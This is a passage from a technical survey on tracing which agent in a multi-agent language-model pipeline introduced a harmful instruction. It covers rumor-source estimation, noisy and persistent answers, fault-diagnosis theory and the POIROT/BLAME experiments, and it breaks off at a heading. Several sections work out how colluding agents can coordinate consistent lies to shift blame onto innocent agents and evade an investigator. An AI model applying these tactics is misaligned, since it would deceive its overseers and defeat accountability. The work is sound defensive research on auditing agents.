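Suppose five agents have the instruction. B1 is linked to B2 and B3, and B2 is also linked to B4 and B5. If B1 is the source, the branch at B2 has three members and the other branches have one each, so R(B1) = 120 / (5 × 3) = 8. The same calculation gives 12 for B2, 2 for B3 and 3 each for B4 and B5. B2 is the best guess, but it is the source in only 12 of the 28 possible orders, or 43%.

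The rumor center, the member with the highest score, can be recognised because no branch leading away from it contains more than half of the infected members. This property helps to explain why a snapshot gives so little information about the source. When everyone has three neighbours and the rumour has spread widely, every way of dividing the infected members among the source's three branches is equally likely. The chance that no branch holds more than half is one in four, which is the success rate that Shah and Zaman prove for *d* = 3. The same paper proves that the rate cannot exceed one half on any regular tree. Choi and colleagues credit Shah and Zaman with the tighter limit of 31%.

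A line is the worst case, and the success rate there falls towards zero as the rumour spreads. If sixteen people in a row have heard a rumour that can travel both ways, the two in the middle are the most likely sources, each with a probability of just under 20%. In a pipeline with a known order, messages pass in only one direction, so an investigator who can see which agents hold the instruction can identify the earliest of them as the introducer.

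Shah and Zaman found better results on some irregular networks. On trees that grow more slowly than regular ones, and fairly evenly in every direction, the success rate approaches 100%. In simulations on a map of the internet and on the US power grid, their method found the source or came within a few links of it. Coming that close may be enough to contain an outbreak, but an investigator would still blame the wrong agent.

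A list of suspects known to include the source can improve the guess (Dong, Zhang and Tan, 2013, *Rooting out the Rumor Culprit from Suspects*). In a pipeline, the suspects might be the agents that read outside material. The source is hardest to identify when the suspects form a single connected group, so a list of neighbours helps less than a list of the same length scattered across the network.

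### Questioning the members of a network

Choi and colleagues combine the snapshot with questions. The investigator has a budget *K* and can ask each member the identity question and, after a "no", the direction question. Identity answers are true with probability *p*, which must be above 1/2. Direction answers are true with probability *q*, which must be above 1/*d*, the chance of picking the right neighbour at random. A false direction answer is equally likely to name any of the other neighbours. Repeated answers are independent, as on the chain.

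In 2017, Choi and colleagues used only identity questions when the investigator asks everything in one batch. When the investigator can choose each question based on earlier answers, they used both kinds of question but assumed that identity answers are always true. In *Necessary and Sufficient Budgets in Information Source Finding with Querying*, Choi and Yi (2018) allowed both kinds of answer to be false in both settings. The 2020 paper extends the 2018 model.

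In the batch algorithm, *r* is the number of times the investigator asks each member.

1. Find the rumor center and select the *K*/*r* infected members closest to it, counting links.
2. Ask each of them the pair of questions *r* times.
3. List every member that answered "yes" to the identity question at least half the time.
4. Take the neighbour that each member named most often as its sender, and draw an arrow from sender to receiver. Find the member with the most others downstream of it.
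5. If that member is also on the list from step 3, name it as the source. Otherwise, pool the two results and name the candidate with the highest rumor centrality.

A higher *r* makes each member's answers more reliable, but the group must then have fewer members, so it is more likely to leave out the source.

The adaptive algorithm starts at the rumor center and asks the pair of questions *r* times. It then moves to the neighbour named most often and does the same there, continuing until the budget runs out. If a member always claims to be the source, and so never gives a direction, the algorithm moves to a random neighbour. Because any "yes" may be false, the algorithm continues past the first one and records which members mostly answered "yes" and which member it visited most. The members around the true source tend to point back to it, so the walk keeps returning there. The algorithm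 makes its final choice as in step 5.

### How the budget grows with the required certainty

Choi and colleagues calculated two budgets for a success rate of 1 − δ. No algorithm of the same general type can reach that rate with less than the necessary budget, and their own algorithm reaches it with the sufficient budget. The table shows how both budgets grow as δ shrinks, omitting factors that depend on *d*, *p*, *q* and the timing of the spread.

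| Type of questioning | Necessary budget | Sufficient budget |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | (1/δ)^½ / log log(1/δ) | (1/δ) / log log(1/δ) |
| Adaptive, identity answers may be false | log(1/δ) / log log(1/δ) | log²(1/δ) / log log(1/δ) |
| Adaptive, identity answers always true | log^½(1/δ) / log log(1/δ) | log(1/δ) / log log(1/δ) |

The theorem in the 2020 paper gives the necessary budget in the last row only for *p* = 1, although the introduction states it as if it applied to adaptive questioning in general.

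Batch and adaptive questioning need different numbers of questions because of the shape of the network. The source is probably near the rumor center, so the number of infected members hardly matters once it is large. To reduce the risk of missing the source, the investigator has to search further from the center, and the number of members within a given distance multiplies with every extra link. A batch has to include all of them, whereas an adaptive search questions only the members along the path it follows.

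Suppose each member has three neighbours, *p* = 0.7, *q* = 0.6 and δ = 0.05. Then about 8,950 pairs of questions are enough for a batch and 194 for an adaptive search. Cutting δ to 0.005 multiplies the sufficient number by about 7.3 for a batch but only 1.7 for an adaptive search.

The gap between the necessary and sufficient budgets arises instead because Choi and colleagues used majority votes, which discard some information. The best possible estimate would weigh every answer together with the snapshot, but they found this too hard to compute or analyse. It is unclear how much of the gap a better algorithm could close. The necessary budgets also apply only to batches chosen by distance from the rumor center and to adaptive searches that move one link at a time. A search that jumped between distant members might need fewer questions.

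### What the simulations found

The simulations suggest that the sufficient budgets are larger than necessary. For a batch of identity questions with *p* = 0.7 and three neighbours per member, the 2017 formula gives 6,156 questions for a 95% success rate. In simulation, 766 questions found the source more than 90% of the time when the investigator repeated questions to the same members. When the investigator instead spread 766 questions over as many members as possible, asking each member once, the success rate was about 40%. At *p* = 0.6, the success rate reached 90% with 1,000 questions and repetition, but stayed below 50% with 1,500 questions and no repetition.

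In 2020, Choi and colleagues ran both algorithms on a Facebook network of 4,039 people and 88,234 friendships, with *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.3. The adaptive algorithm needed a budget of about 600 units to find the source more than 90% of the time, and the batch algorithm needed more than 4,000. Each unit covers a pair of questions, so 600 units can mean up to 1,200 questions.

Even when *q* is only 0.3, the true sender stands out after a few repetitions. People in this network have 44 friends on average, so the false answers are scattered over dozens of names, and a randomly chosen friend would be the right one only about 2% of the time. A respondent that lied equally often but always named the same innocent friend would make the sender much harder to identify.

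The budgets are also large compared with the number of people. Each simulated rumour reached at most 400 people, so 600 pairs are more than enough to question each person once, and 4,000 are enough to question each ten times. The results therefore depend heavily on getting new information from repeated questions.

### When asking again gives the same answer

Persistent answers remove the independence that repetition relies on. (Whether language models answer this way is a question for experiments.)

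An investigator who is unaware of this might follow the majority-vote plan and ask each question 29 times. All 29 answers from a witness would be copies of the first, so the plan would find the introducer 24% of the time, the same rate as asking four questions in total. The investigator would still calculate a success rate above 95%. Noisy binary search has the same problem, because it would count each copy as new evidence and could assign almost all the probability to the wrong agent.

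An investigator can check whether a witness's answers are independent by repeating the same question. If answers were independent and true 70% of the time, a witness would give ten identical answers in a row only about 3% of the time, and the chance of three witnesses all doing so would be about 1 in 45,000. Identical answers could also mean that the witnesses are almost always truthful, but then they should agree with one another. If A7 always says that the instruction had already arrived and A9 always says that it had not, at least one of them is persistently wrong.

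When answers are persistent, arrival questions can provide at most one answer from each of A2 to A16. Only A6's answer separates A5 from A6 as suspects, and at *p* = 0.7 it cannot shift the odds between them beyond 7 to 3.

Even when every answer is true, the investigator is left with considerable doubt. Suppose A5 introduced the instruction and all fifteen answers happen to be true. Blaming A4 or A6 would require one answer to be false, blaming A3 or A7 would require two, and so on. Each step away from A5 multiplies the probability by 3/7. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, A5 has a probability of 40%, and A4 and A6 have 17% each. To be at least 95% sure of including the introducer, the investigator has to suspect all seven agents from A2 to A8.

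For an introducer far from both ends of a long chain, the answers can justify a probability of at most 2*p* − 1, which is 40% at *p* = 0.7 and 80% at *p* = 0.9. At *p* = 0.7, all fifteen answers are true only about 0.5% of the time. An investigator who questions all fifteen agents and names the suspect that best fits their answers, breaking ties at random, correctly identifies A5 about 26% of the time, barely better than the 24% from four questions. The main benefit of asking everyone is a more reliable shortlist of neighbours.

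Sorting a list raises a similar difficulty when each pair of items can be compared only once. Gu and Xu cite a proof that nobody can then reliably recover the exact order. They also cite an algorithm by Geissmann and colleagues for error rates below 1/16. The maximum distance between an item's position in the algorithm's output and its true place grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

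To learn more about A5 and A6, the investigator needs another witness to the handoff between them. Asking A7 or A16 does not help, because both received the instruction in either case. But the investigator can ask A5, the sender, whether the message it passed on contained the instruction. If the sender's errors are independent of the receiver's, two matching answers shift the odds to 49 to 9. If the sender and receiver both give true answers about every handoff on the chain, the probability that A5 introduced the instruction rises from 40% to 69%. Any further evidence about a handoff has to come from a record.

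### Persistent answers in a network

Boczkowski, Korman and Rodeh (2016), in *Searching a Tree with Permanently Noisy Advice*, studied how to find a target hidden in a tree. Each node points to one of its neighbours, and its answer never changes. Sound nodes point towards the target. Each node has a fixed probability, the fault rate, of being faulty, in which case it points to a random neighbour.

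The simplest example is a star, a central node connected to many others, one of which is the target. If the central node gives a fresh answer each time, asking it a few times reveals the target, however large the star is. If its answer is permanent and wrong, the searcher has to check the other nodes one by one, so the expected number of questions grows in proportion to the size of the star.

On larger trees, the search becomes infeasible once the fault rate exceeds roughly 1/√Δ, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours that any node has. If the target is *D* levels below the root, the tree has about Δ^*D* other nodes at that depth, most of them about 2*D* steps from the target. One of these can look at least as convincing as the target if nearly all the nodes on the path between them are faulty, which has a probability of roughly the fault rate to the power 2*D*. The expected number of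 convincing wrong nodes is therefore about (fault rate² × Δ)^*D*, which grows exponentially with depth when the fault rate is above 1/√Δ and shrinks when it is below. Below the threshold, Boczkowski and colleagues give an algorithm in which the number of questions grows only with the square of log *n*, apart from factors that depend on Δ.

With 44 neighbours, the average in the Facebook network, the threshold is about 15%. In the simulation by Choi and colleagues, direction answers were false 70% of the time, so their result probably depends on getting a fresh answer each time a question is repeated. The comparison is loose because the Facebook network is not a tree. Boczkowski and colleagues also assume that a searcher who reaches the target recognises it. An investigator can't rely on this, because the agent that introduced the instruction can deny doing so.

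The threshold falls further in a second version of the model, where nodes are still faulty at random but an adversary chooses in advance where each would point if faulty. For a searcher that moves from node to node, the threshold is about 1/Δ, or roughly 2% with 44 neighbours.

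## What questioning can establish when the liars cooperate

Colluding agents can make their false answers consistent with one another and with the true answers an investigator receives. The investigator can then reach the wrong conclusion without finding any contradiction.

### One lie that leaves no contradiction

On the chain of sixteen agents, one well-placed lie is enough to make the halving search blame the wrong agent. A5 introduced the harmful instruction but says that it had already arrived, so the search blames A4, as in the earlier example with a single liar. Questioning the other agents would not correct the mistake.

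| What happened | A1 to A4 say | A5 says | A6 to A16 say |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 introduced the instruction and lies | No (true) | Yes (false) | Yes (true) |
| A4 introduced the instruction and every agent is honest | No (true) | Yes (true) | Yes (true) |

The sixteen answers are the same in both rows, so any rule that uses them to identify A5 as the culprit in the first case would also do so in the second, where A5 is innocent. As long as A5 keeps giving the same answers, no number of arrival questions can distinguish the two cases.

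Suspects close together in the chain are hard to tell apart because few honest answers depend on which of them introduced the instruction. If agent *y* introduced it rather than an earlier agent *x*, only the *y* − *x* agents after *x*, up to and including *y*, would honestly answer differently. If up to *t* agents may lie, the two cases can produce identical answers whenever *y* − *x* is 2*t* or less, because some of the differing answers can be lies in one case and the rest can be lies in the other. With one possible liar, arrival questions are only sure to separate suspects at least three places apart, such as A2 and A5.

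Other questions help a little by ruling out an honest A4 as the introducer. An honest A4 that had introduced the instruction would admit it, and would also admit that its message to A5 contained the instruction. When A5 is guilty, A4 denies both. But a dishonest A4 that had introduced the instruction would also deny both, and A5 would then be telling the truth. Either way, A4 says it sent a clean message and A5 says it received a contaminated one. No other agent saw the handoff, so the investigator can't tell which of them is lying.

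### What the boundary still proves

Two neighbouring agents form a boundary pair if the first says that its message was clean on arrival and the second says that its message already contained the harmful instruction. A boundary pair always includes the introducer or a liar, however the other agents in the chain behave.

1. Suppose that neither agent in the pair answered falsely.
2. The first agent then received a clean message.
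3. The second agent received the instruction, and its message came straight from the first.
4. The instruction therefore entered at the first agent, which makes that agent the introducer.
5. So if the first agent is not the introducer, at least one of the two answers is false.

The proof holds for any number of liars, whether or not they act independently, but it requires the investigator to know who sent messages to whom. Honest mistakes count as lies in the proof.

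A halving search always finds a boundary pair, no matter how many of the answers are false, and here it takes four questions. A1's input was clean and A16's output contained the instruction, so the answers must change from "no" to "yes" somewhere. At either end of the chain, the known input or output stands in for the missing answer.

In the example, the boundary pair is A4 and A5. If only the introducer has lied, the pair always contains it, so the investigator has narrowed sixteen suspects to two. *Diagnosabilities of regular networks*, a paper on finding faulty processors, distinguishes a precise strategy, which identifies exactly the faulty ones, from a pessimistic strategy, which narrows them to a small set. A boundary pair is the pessimistic kind of result, which may be enough for an operator who can suspend both agents but doesn't justify blaming either one.

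### How colluders move the boundary

Suppose A5 introduced the instruction and is colluding with A6 and A7. A1 to A4 truthfully say "no" and A8 to A16 truthfully say "yes". The three colluders can choose where the answers change from "no" to "yes".

| A5, A6 and A7 say | Boundary pair | Agent the search blames |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | A4 and A5 | A4 |
| No, yes, yes | A5 and A6 | A5 |
| No, no, yes | A6 and A7 | A6 |
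| No, no, no | A7 and A8 | A7 |

The answers in each row could have come from sixteen honest agents. Each pair contains at least one colluder, but the pairs in the last two rows do not contain the introducer. If the investigator knows that the only liars are a block of up to *m* neighbours and that the introducer is one of them, a single boundary leaves 2*m* suspects, *m* on each side. With three colluders, that is six. The arrival answers leave seven suspects if the introducer might instead be an honest agent just upstream of the liars. Such an agent might, for example, have copied the instruction from a web page and admit it when asked directly.

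Kozma and Lazos extend their re-routing method to a block of colluding neighbours by building a separate path for each suspect that contains no other suspect. Like their other methods, this depends on new traffic.

Colluders can move the boundary by *m* places without leaving a contradiction only if *m* agents in a row answer falsely. Blaming A9 for what A5 did, for example, would take lies from A6, A7, A8 and A9. An investigator who has questioned every agent and found only one change in their answers can therefore rule out an introducer far from that change, as long as a long run of adjacent liars is implausible.

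A halving search questions only a few agents, so it lacks this protection. A9 alone can draw the blame to itself by saying that its message was clean, as in the first example of a false report. A colluder might do this on purpose if the attacker would rather have A9 removed than A5. The boundary pair, A9 and A10, contains a liar, as proved, but the investigator never questions A5, and removing A9 from the pipeline leaves the introducer in place.

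Asking A8 one more question would expose this lie. A8 would say that it received the instruction, whereas A9 says that A8's message was clean. Since every agent after the introducer passed the instruction on, a "yes" followed by a "no" means that one of the two neighbours answered falsely, so it is worth questioning the agent just upstream of the one the search blames. If A8 is also a colluder, it can say "no" too, and the contradiction is then between A7 and A8.

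Questioning everyone would reveal two boundary pairs, A5 with A6 and A9 with A10. Honest reports would produce only one, so at least one agent has lied. The explanation with the fewest liars is that A5 introduced the instruction and A9 lied. But if there could be three liars, A9 might be the introducer, with A6, A7 and A8 lying to incriminate A5. Choosing the explanation with the fewest liars is safe only when the limit on the number of liars rules out the others.

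### Units that test one another

In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966) set out the first model of fault diagnosis, in which processors, which they called units, test one another. Sound units test others correctly, faulty units may report anything, and at most *t* units are faulty. Engineers now call this the PMC model, after their initials.

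The three were thinking of broken hardware, but a faulty unit in their model can behave as arbitrarily as what engineers now call a Byzantine one (Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022, *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors*). Because the model allows every combination of false results, its guarantees also hold against liars who plan their answers together.

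If up to *t* units may be faulty, identifying all the faulty ones takes at least 2*t* + 1 units. Suppose there are only 2*t*, split into two groups of *t*, and every unit reports that its own group is sound and the other is faulty. The reports are the same whichever group is lying, so the investigator cannot tell which to believe. With sixteen units, the investigator can therefore handle at most seven faulty ones, because eight could form a group as large as the sound one.

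If 2*t* + 1 units all test each other and at most *t* are faulty, the investigator can always identify the faulty ones. At least *t* + 1 units are sound, and they all report one another as sound, so the investigator can find a loop of *t* + 1 units in which each reports the next as sound. Sound units report correctly, so if one unit in the loop is sound, the next must be too, and so on around the loop. The loop has too many units for all of them to be faulty, so they must all be sound, and their tests show which of the other units are faulty.

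*Corruption Detection on Networks* (Alon, Mossel and Pemantle, 2015) uses a puzzle to show how sharp this limit is. Of 100 machines, 51 work and 49 are broken and may report anything about the others. If every machine tests every other, a majority vote classifies each one correctly: a working machine has 50 working testers against 49 broken ones, and a broken machine has 51 against 48. If only 50 machines work, the broken ones can call each other working and the working ones broken, and the investigator cannot identify even one working machine.

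Preparata and colleagues also proved that each unit needs at least *t* testers. If fewer than *t* units test unit X and all of them are faulty, their verdicts on X carry no information. X could be either faulty or sound, because even counting X, the number of faulty units would stay within the cap. Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, showed that having 2*t* + 1 units and *t* testers for each is also sufficient when no two units test each other.

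When units have too few testers, an investigator may be unable to identify every faulty one. Suppose five units, U1 to U5, form a ring in which each tests the next, and at most two are faulty. U5 calls U1 faulty, U1 calls U2 faulty, and the other three tests come back "sound". U1 must be faulty, because otherwise U5, U4, U3 and U2 would all have to be. But only U1 tests U2, so the investigator cannot tell whether U2 is faulty as well.

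Finding one faulty unit takes far fewer tests than finding them all. With sixteen units and up to seven faults, identifying every faulty unit takes at least 16 × 7 = 112 tests. A design by Preparata and colleagues finds at least one with 28 tests. The operator can then replace that unit and start again. Sixteen tests arranged in a ring are enough to find one if no more than five units are faulty.

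### When an honest majority is not enough

Alon and colleagues asked whether an investigator could identify most of the honest and corrupt members of a network with fewer tests, even if the corrupt ones coordinate however they like. Whether this is possible depends on how well connected the network is. In an expander, each member may have only a limited number of neighbours, but every small group has more neighbours outside the group than it has members. On a strong enough expander, the investigator can identify almost everyone with certainty if the honest members outnumber the corrupt ones, even by one.

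The method begins by grouping neighbours that vouch for each other. Each connected group is all honest or all corrupt, because an honest member never vouches for a corrupt one. In an expander, most of the honest members end up in one very large group. If that group contains more than half of the network, it must be honest, and its members' reports identify nearly everyone else. When the honest majority is narrow, there may be two large rival groups. The reports still contain enough information to decide between them, but Alon and colleagues proved that the general problem of finding a consistent honest majority is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

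Unlike an expander, a chain splits into short pieces when a few members are removed. Suppose the sixteen agents form a chain and, as in the PMC model, an honest agent knows whether its neighbours are honest. Suppose also that A4, A8 and A12 are corrupt. They separate the others into four groups: A1 to A3, A5 to A7, A9 to A11, and A13 to A16. One of these groups is also corrupt. Each agent in a group vouches for its neighbours in that group and accuses any neighbour outside it, while A4, A8 and A12 accuse both of their neighbours. The reports are the same whichever group is corrupt, so the investigator cannot be sure that any particular agent is honest, even though at most seven of the sixteen are corrupt.

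The share of liars needed falls as the chain grows. On a chain of 10,000 agents, the same construction takes 199 corrupt ones, or about 2%. *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (2018) studies how hard it is for an attacker to compute the smallest set of members to corrupt in a given network.

A pipeline with a coordinator at the centre can be even weaker. Suppose that fifteen workers exchange messages only with a coordinator, and that two of these sixteen agents, the coordinator and one worker, are corrupt. The coordinator accuses every worker and every worker accuses the coordinator. If at least two agents are honest, the coordinator must be corrupt. But then its accusations are unreliable, and no other agent can report on the workers, so the investigator cannot certify any of the fourteen honest workers.

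These limits apply to judging which agents are honest, and an investigator may be able to find the agent that introduced the instruction without judging the honesty of every agent. But real agents know less than those in the model, and Alon and colleagues leave open what happens when honest members sometimes misjudge their neighbours.

### A third witness to each handoff

A disputed handoff amounts to two agents accusing each other. According to a later result in the PMC model, restated in *The g-good-neighbor diagnosability of product networks under the PMC model* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2025), the investigator can tell two possible sets of faulty units apart only if some unit outside both sets tests a unit that belongs to just one of them. To tell whether A4 or A5 is lying, the investigator therefore needs another witness that knows what passed between them, which an ordinary chain does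 not have.

The two-camps argument gives the number of witnesses required. If 2*t* agents saw a message and up to *t* of them may be lying, half can say that it was clean and half that it contained the instruction, and either half could be the liars. With 2*t* + 1 witnesses, the majority is always right. If the only witnesses are the sender and the receiver, a lie by one of them will make their accounts conflict, but the conflict doesn't show who lied. A third witness, such as a router that reads every message, resolves the dispute if at most one of the three lies. If two witnesses may collude, each handoff needs five.

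A third witness protects only the handoff it observes. In the sixteen-agent chain, the liar could be at any of the fifteen handoffs, so an operator needs a third witness at every one to cope with a single liar. The same router could serve at all of them if the investigator can rely on it as a separate witness. If the attacker controls both the router and A5, the two can outvote A4. Signed messages can replace the extra witnesses, because A5 could support its account by producing the contaminated message with A4's signature on it. *Catching moles in sensor networks* describes a marking scheme designed to work even when the forwarding nodes collude.

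### When many witnesses follow one script

In some pipelines, many agents witness the same event, for example when they all read a shared message board. Suppose nine of them say whether the harmful instruction was on the board at a certain time, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right about 90% of the time. As the number of such witnesses grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches zero, a result that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785.

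Now suppose that, with probability *c*, all the witnesses follow one false script. They might be colluding, or they might all have read the same falsified memory entry. Otherwise they answer independently, as before. If *e* is the chance that an independent majority is wrong, the total chance of a wrong verdict is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *e*

Asking more witnesses reduces *e* but doesn't change *c*, so the error can never fall below *c*. With *c* = 0.2 and nine witnesses, the error is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.099, or about 28%.

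| Number of witnesses | Majority right if all are independent | Majority right if *c* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 56% |
| 3 | 78% | 63% |
| 9 | 90% | 72% |
| 15 | 95% | 76% |
| 29 | 99% | 79% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% |

An investigator who wants to be right 95% of the time cannot succeed by adding witnesses unless *c* is below 5%.

Part of the gap in the table arises because the script lowers each witness's accuracy from 70% to 56%. If each witness is instead right 70% of the time overall, with and without the script combined, it must be right 87.5% of the time when there is no script. Nine such witnesses give a correct majority 79.8% of the time, compared with 90% for nine independent ones. Testing witnesses one at a time would not distinguish the two groups, so experiments have to measure how often the witnesses' errors coincide.

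Shared scripts also make unanimous answers less trustworthy. Nine independent witnesses who are each right 70% of the time will all be right together only 4% of the time. With *c* = 0.2, unanimous true answers therefore occur in about 3% of cases and unanimous false answers in about 20%, so when all nine agree, they are wrong 86% of the time. A seven-to-two split is much better evidence, because witnesses following a shared script would all agree. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand, the majority in such a split is right nearly 99% of the time. Unanimity is less suspicious when witnesses are more accurate. If each is right 87.5% of the time, a unanimous answer is wrong 45% of the time.

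The reversal depends on every colluder giving the same answer. Colluders who expect an investigator to distrust unanimity can have one or two of them dissent. A split vote would then be no safer than a unanimous one, and the error would still be at least *c* as long as the false answer kept its majority.

### Watching what agents do

Questioning is limited because it relies on what agents say about their actions. An observer who can see the actions themselves is in a much stronger position, even when no single action looks wrong. *Identifying the Deviator* (Alon, Gunby and colleagues, 2022) considers a group of players who are each supposed to follow a known rule, which may involve chance. If they all do, they almost always reach a certain target. When they miss it because one player deviated, an outside observer can usually tell which one.

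In the main example, Alice and Bob take turns tossing fair coins. Heads moves a marker one step to the right, and tails moves it one step to the left. With fair tosses, the marker is certain to return to its starting point eventually. Suppose it never does, because one of them has been choosing results instead of tossing. Counting heads may not reveal the cheat, who can see the other player's tosses and respond to them.

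The cheat has to move right when the honest player's tosses carry the marker dangerously far left. The cheat must also move left at other times to avoid an obvious bias, and this keeps the marker fairly close to the start. An honest toss increases the square of the marker's distance from the start by one on average, so the cheat's moves have to reduce it. The observer identifies the cheat with probability 1 by checking whose moves reduce the squared distance and applying two simpler tests for bias. The proof uses an infinite sequence of tosses, so it does not establish how soon an observer could be confident.

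The general theorem covers any finite number of players, *n*, with a finite set of possible actions each. If they would miss the target with probability less than ε when all follow their rules, some method of assigning blame has at most this chance of accusing an innocent player:

2 × √((*n* − 1) × ε)

If honest players always reach the target, the chance of a false accusation is zero. With sixteen players, guaranteeing that this chance stays below 5% requires honest players to miss the target no more than about once in 24,000 runs. If they would miss it once in 1,000 runs, the guaranteed limit rises to 24%.

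The proof first assumes that the observer knows how each player would deviate, but not which one did. For each player, the observer divides the probability of the recorded actions under the deviation by their probability under the prescribed rule, and blames the player with the highest ratio. An innocent player is blamed only if its ratio happens to be at least as high as the deviator's, which is rare when the players can easily reach the target by following their prescribed rules. The proof then treats the problem as a game between the observer and an adversary who chooses the deviation. A standard theorem guarantees that a single method works against every deviation, but the proof does not show how to construct it.

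Some doubt about who cheated is unavoidable when honest players can miss the target. Suppose two players should each choose 1 with a probability of 1% and 0 otherwise, and the target is to avoid two 1s. Honest players miss it once in 10,000 runs on average. A player who always chooses 1 causes a miss in 1% of runs, but the observer then sees only two 1s and cannot tell who cheated. Any method must blame one of them, and for at least one of the two possible cheaters, it will blame the wrong player at least half the time.

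The theorem requires a known rule for every player, a complete record of their actions and a single deviator. The first condition is hard to meet in a pipeline of language models, because few operators could state how likely each agent should be to produce each possible message. The theorem also identifies only the player who broke the rules, and that player may not be the introducer. If A5 was told to copy whatever a web page said, and the page contained the harmful instruction, A5 followed its rule by copying it. For the theorem to cover this case, the observer would have to count the page as another player and specify what it should have contained.

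An observer with a complete record of a plain command moving down the chain would hardly need the theorem, because the first message containing the command would point to A5. The theorem matters more when the harm builds up through many choices that each look acceptable, but even then it does not cover collusion. Alon and colleagues say that their proof fails when several players deviate together, and they do not know whether a similar result holds.

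## Experiments that question AI agents about a failure

The theory assumes that a witness tells a limited number of lies or gives wrong answers with a fixed probability. In 2025 and 2026, four teams published experiments in which they questioned language-model agents or had the agents question one another. The guilty agent was hiding something in three of these experiments, but had no reason to hide anything in the largest one.

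### Agents that audit their own failure

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the agents that carried out a task can work out which component made it fail. The usual method is to give one outside model the whole log and ask it for the cause. That model has to fit a very long log in its context and needs knowledge of the field, whereas each agent already has its own part of the log and knowledge of its role.

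The full protocol has five phases.

1. A separate model reads a description of the system and lists every component where a fault could start, including software, hardware and people as well as agents.
2. Each agent rereads the part of the log it took part in. It then writes a report on its own conduct, on anything abnormal in the conduct of others, and on whom it suspects.
3. The agents read a summary of all the reports and question one another. Each may call its model at most eight times before it has to vote.
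4. Each agent votes in private. It can mark one component as faulty, several, or none.
5. A formula adds up the votes, and the components with the highest scores become the verdict.

The agents are prompted to name the component where the fault began, not those that passed it on. The culprit therefore corresponds to the agent that introduces a harmful instruction, although most of the faults are bad analysis.

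One of the three testbeds consists of 121 cases from Who&When, a collection of failure logs in which human experts marked the responsible agent. The systems in these cases have two to four agents, and their failures occurred naturally. The other two testbeds form BLAME, a benchmark that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues built by injecting faults into sessions that otherwise ran normally.

- RehabTeam simulates a clinic that plans robot-assisted walking therapy for children with cerebral palsy. It has three agents (a doctor, a head of rehabilitation and a physiotherapist) and seven possible sources of a fault. In one fault, the doctor understates the patient's pain and dismisses the right plan. In others, the robot's sensors report a false deficit, or a parent presses for too many sessions. The team injected five faults singly, in nine pairs and all together, ten times each, which makes 150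 trials.
- TradingAgents imitates an investment firm with twelve agents and fifteen possible sources. In one fault the news analyst invents a corporate scandal, and in another the analyst whose job is to urge caution argues for maximum exposure. Six faults, injected 17 times each, make 102 trials.

The team ran every experiment on three models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-OSS 20B. Within a system, all the agents and the outside evaluator used the same model. To find out which phases mattered, the team had the agents vote under four conditions: from the log alone, after writing their own reports, after reading everyone's reports, and after the full interrogation. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the verdict was exactly right.

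| Testbed and model | Outside evaluator | Log alone | Own report | All reports | Full interrogation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, DeepSeek | 30.6 | 59.5 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| Who&When, GPT-OSS 120B | 40.5 | 52.1 | 47.9 | 49.6 | 53.7 |
| Who&When, GPT-OSS 20B | 36.4 | 50.4 | 49.6 | 46.3 | 50.4 |
| RehabTeam, DeepSeek | 17.3 | 32.0 | 63.3 | 58.0 | 42.0 |
| RehabTeam, GPT-OSS 120B | 32.0 | 40.7 | 46.7 | 44.7 | 29.3 |
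| RehabTeam, GPT-OSS 20B | 12.7 | 29.3 | 30.7 | 32.0 | 18.7 |
| TradingAgents, DeepSeek | 53.9 | 83.3 | 85.3 | 36.3 | 66.7 |
| TradingAgents, GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 34.3 | 48.0 |
| TradingAgents, GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2 | 37.3 | 66.7 | 53.9 | 50.0 |

Having agents vote after writing their own reports is the only condition that beats the outside evaluator in all nine rows, with a statistically significant difference in eight. Averaged over the rows, writing a report raises accuracy by 8.6 points compared with voting from the log, reading the other reports then lowers it by 12.9, and interrogation raises it by 0.4. On Who&When, where the logs are short, none of these steps makes a statistically significant difference.

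The lead over the outside evaluator is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the formula is given the number of faults in each trial. It returns the highest-scoring component if there is one fault and the top two if there are two. The evaluator had to decide the number itself, and an answer with one component too many counted as wrong. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues put the chance of guessing a RehabTeam fault at below 0.8%, or one in 128 combinations, but if a trial is known to have one fault, picking one of the seven components at random is right 14% of the time. The same advantage inflates the gap between the group and its individual members. With DeepSeek on TradingAgents, no agent's own vote after the full interrogation was exactly right more than 8% of the time, while the group's verdict was right 66.7% of the time. Many of those individual votes named the culprit along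 with other components. Comparisons between the four voting conditions are not affected, since they all use the same formula.

The number of trials also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. With DeepSeek on TradingAgents, independent voting found the culprit in all 17 repetitions of each of five faults, but in only two of the 17 repetitions of the sixth. The 102 trials therefore behave more like six cases than 102, and some of the very small p-values would not stay small if the trials were counted as six.

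### Why writing a report first helped

A model that votes directly from a long log tends to accuse too many components. On TradingAgents, GPT-OSS 20B accused an average of 7.6 of the fifteen components when it voted this way, and 0.5 when it wrote its own report first. With the report, 55% of the agents abstained and 41% named a single component, and those that named any were nearly always right. Abstentions add nothing to any component's score, so the few exact votes decided the verdict, and accuracy rose from 37% to 67%.

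With DeepSeek on RehabTeam, writing reports also helped the three agents identify faults that came from outside the group. In the ten trials where the parent was the only source of the fault, the agents never blamed the parent when they voted from the log, but they did in all ten after writing reports. The number of trials in which they blamed the faulty sensor rose from one to ten. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the improvement to each agent committing to a conclusion in its report, where it has to describe its own conduct and that of each peer, and then restating that conclusion in its vote.

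In one of the exceptions, where the doctor was the only culprit, DeepSeek's agents identified the doctor in seven of ten trials from the log, in three after writing their own reports, and in none after reading one another's reports.

### Why sharing the reports led agents to the wrong culprit

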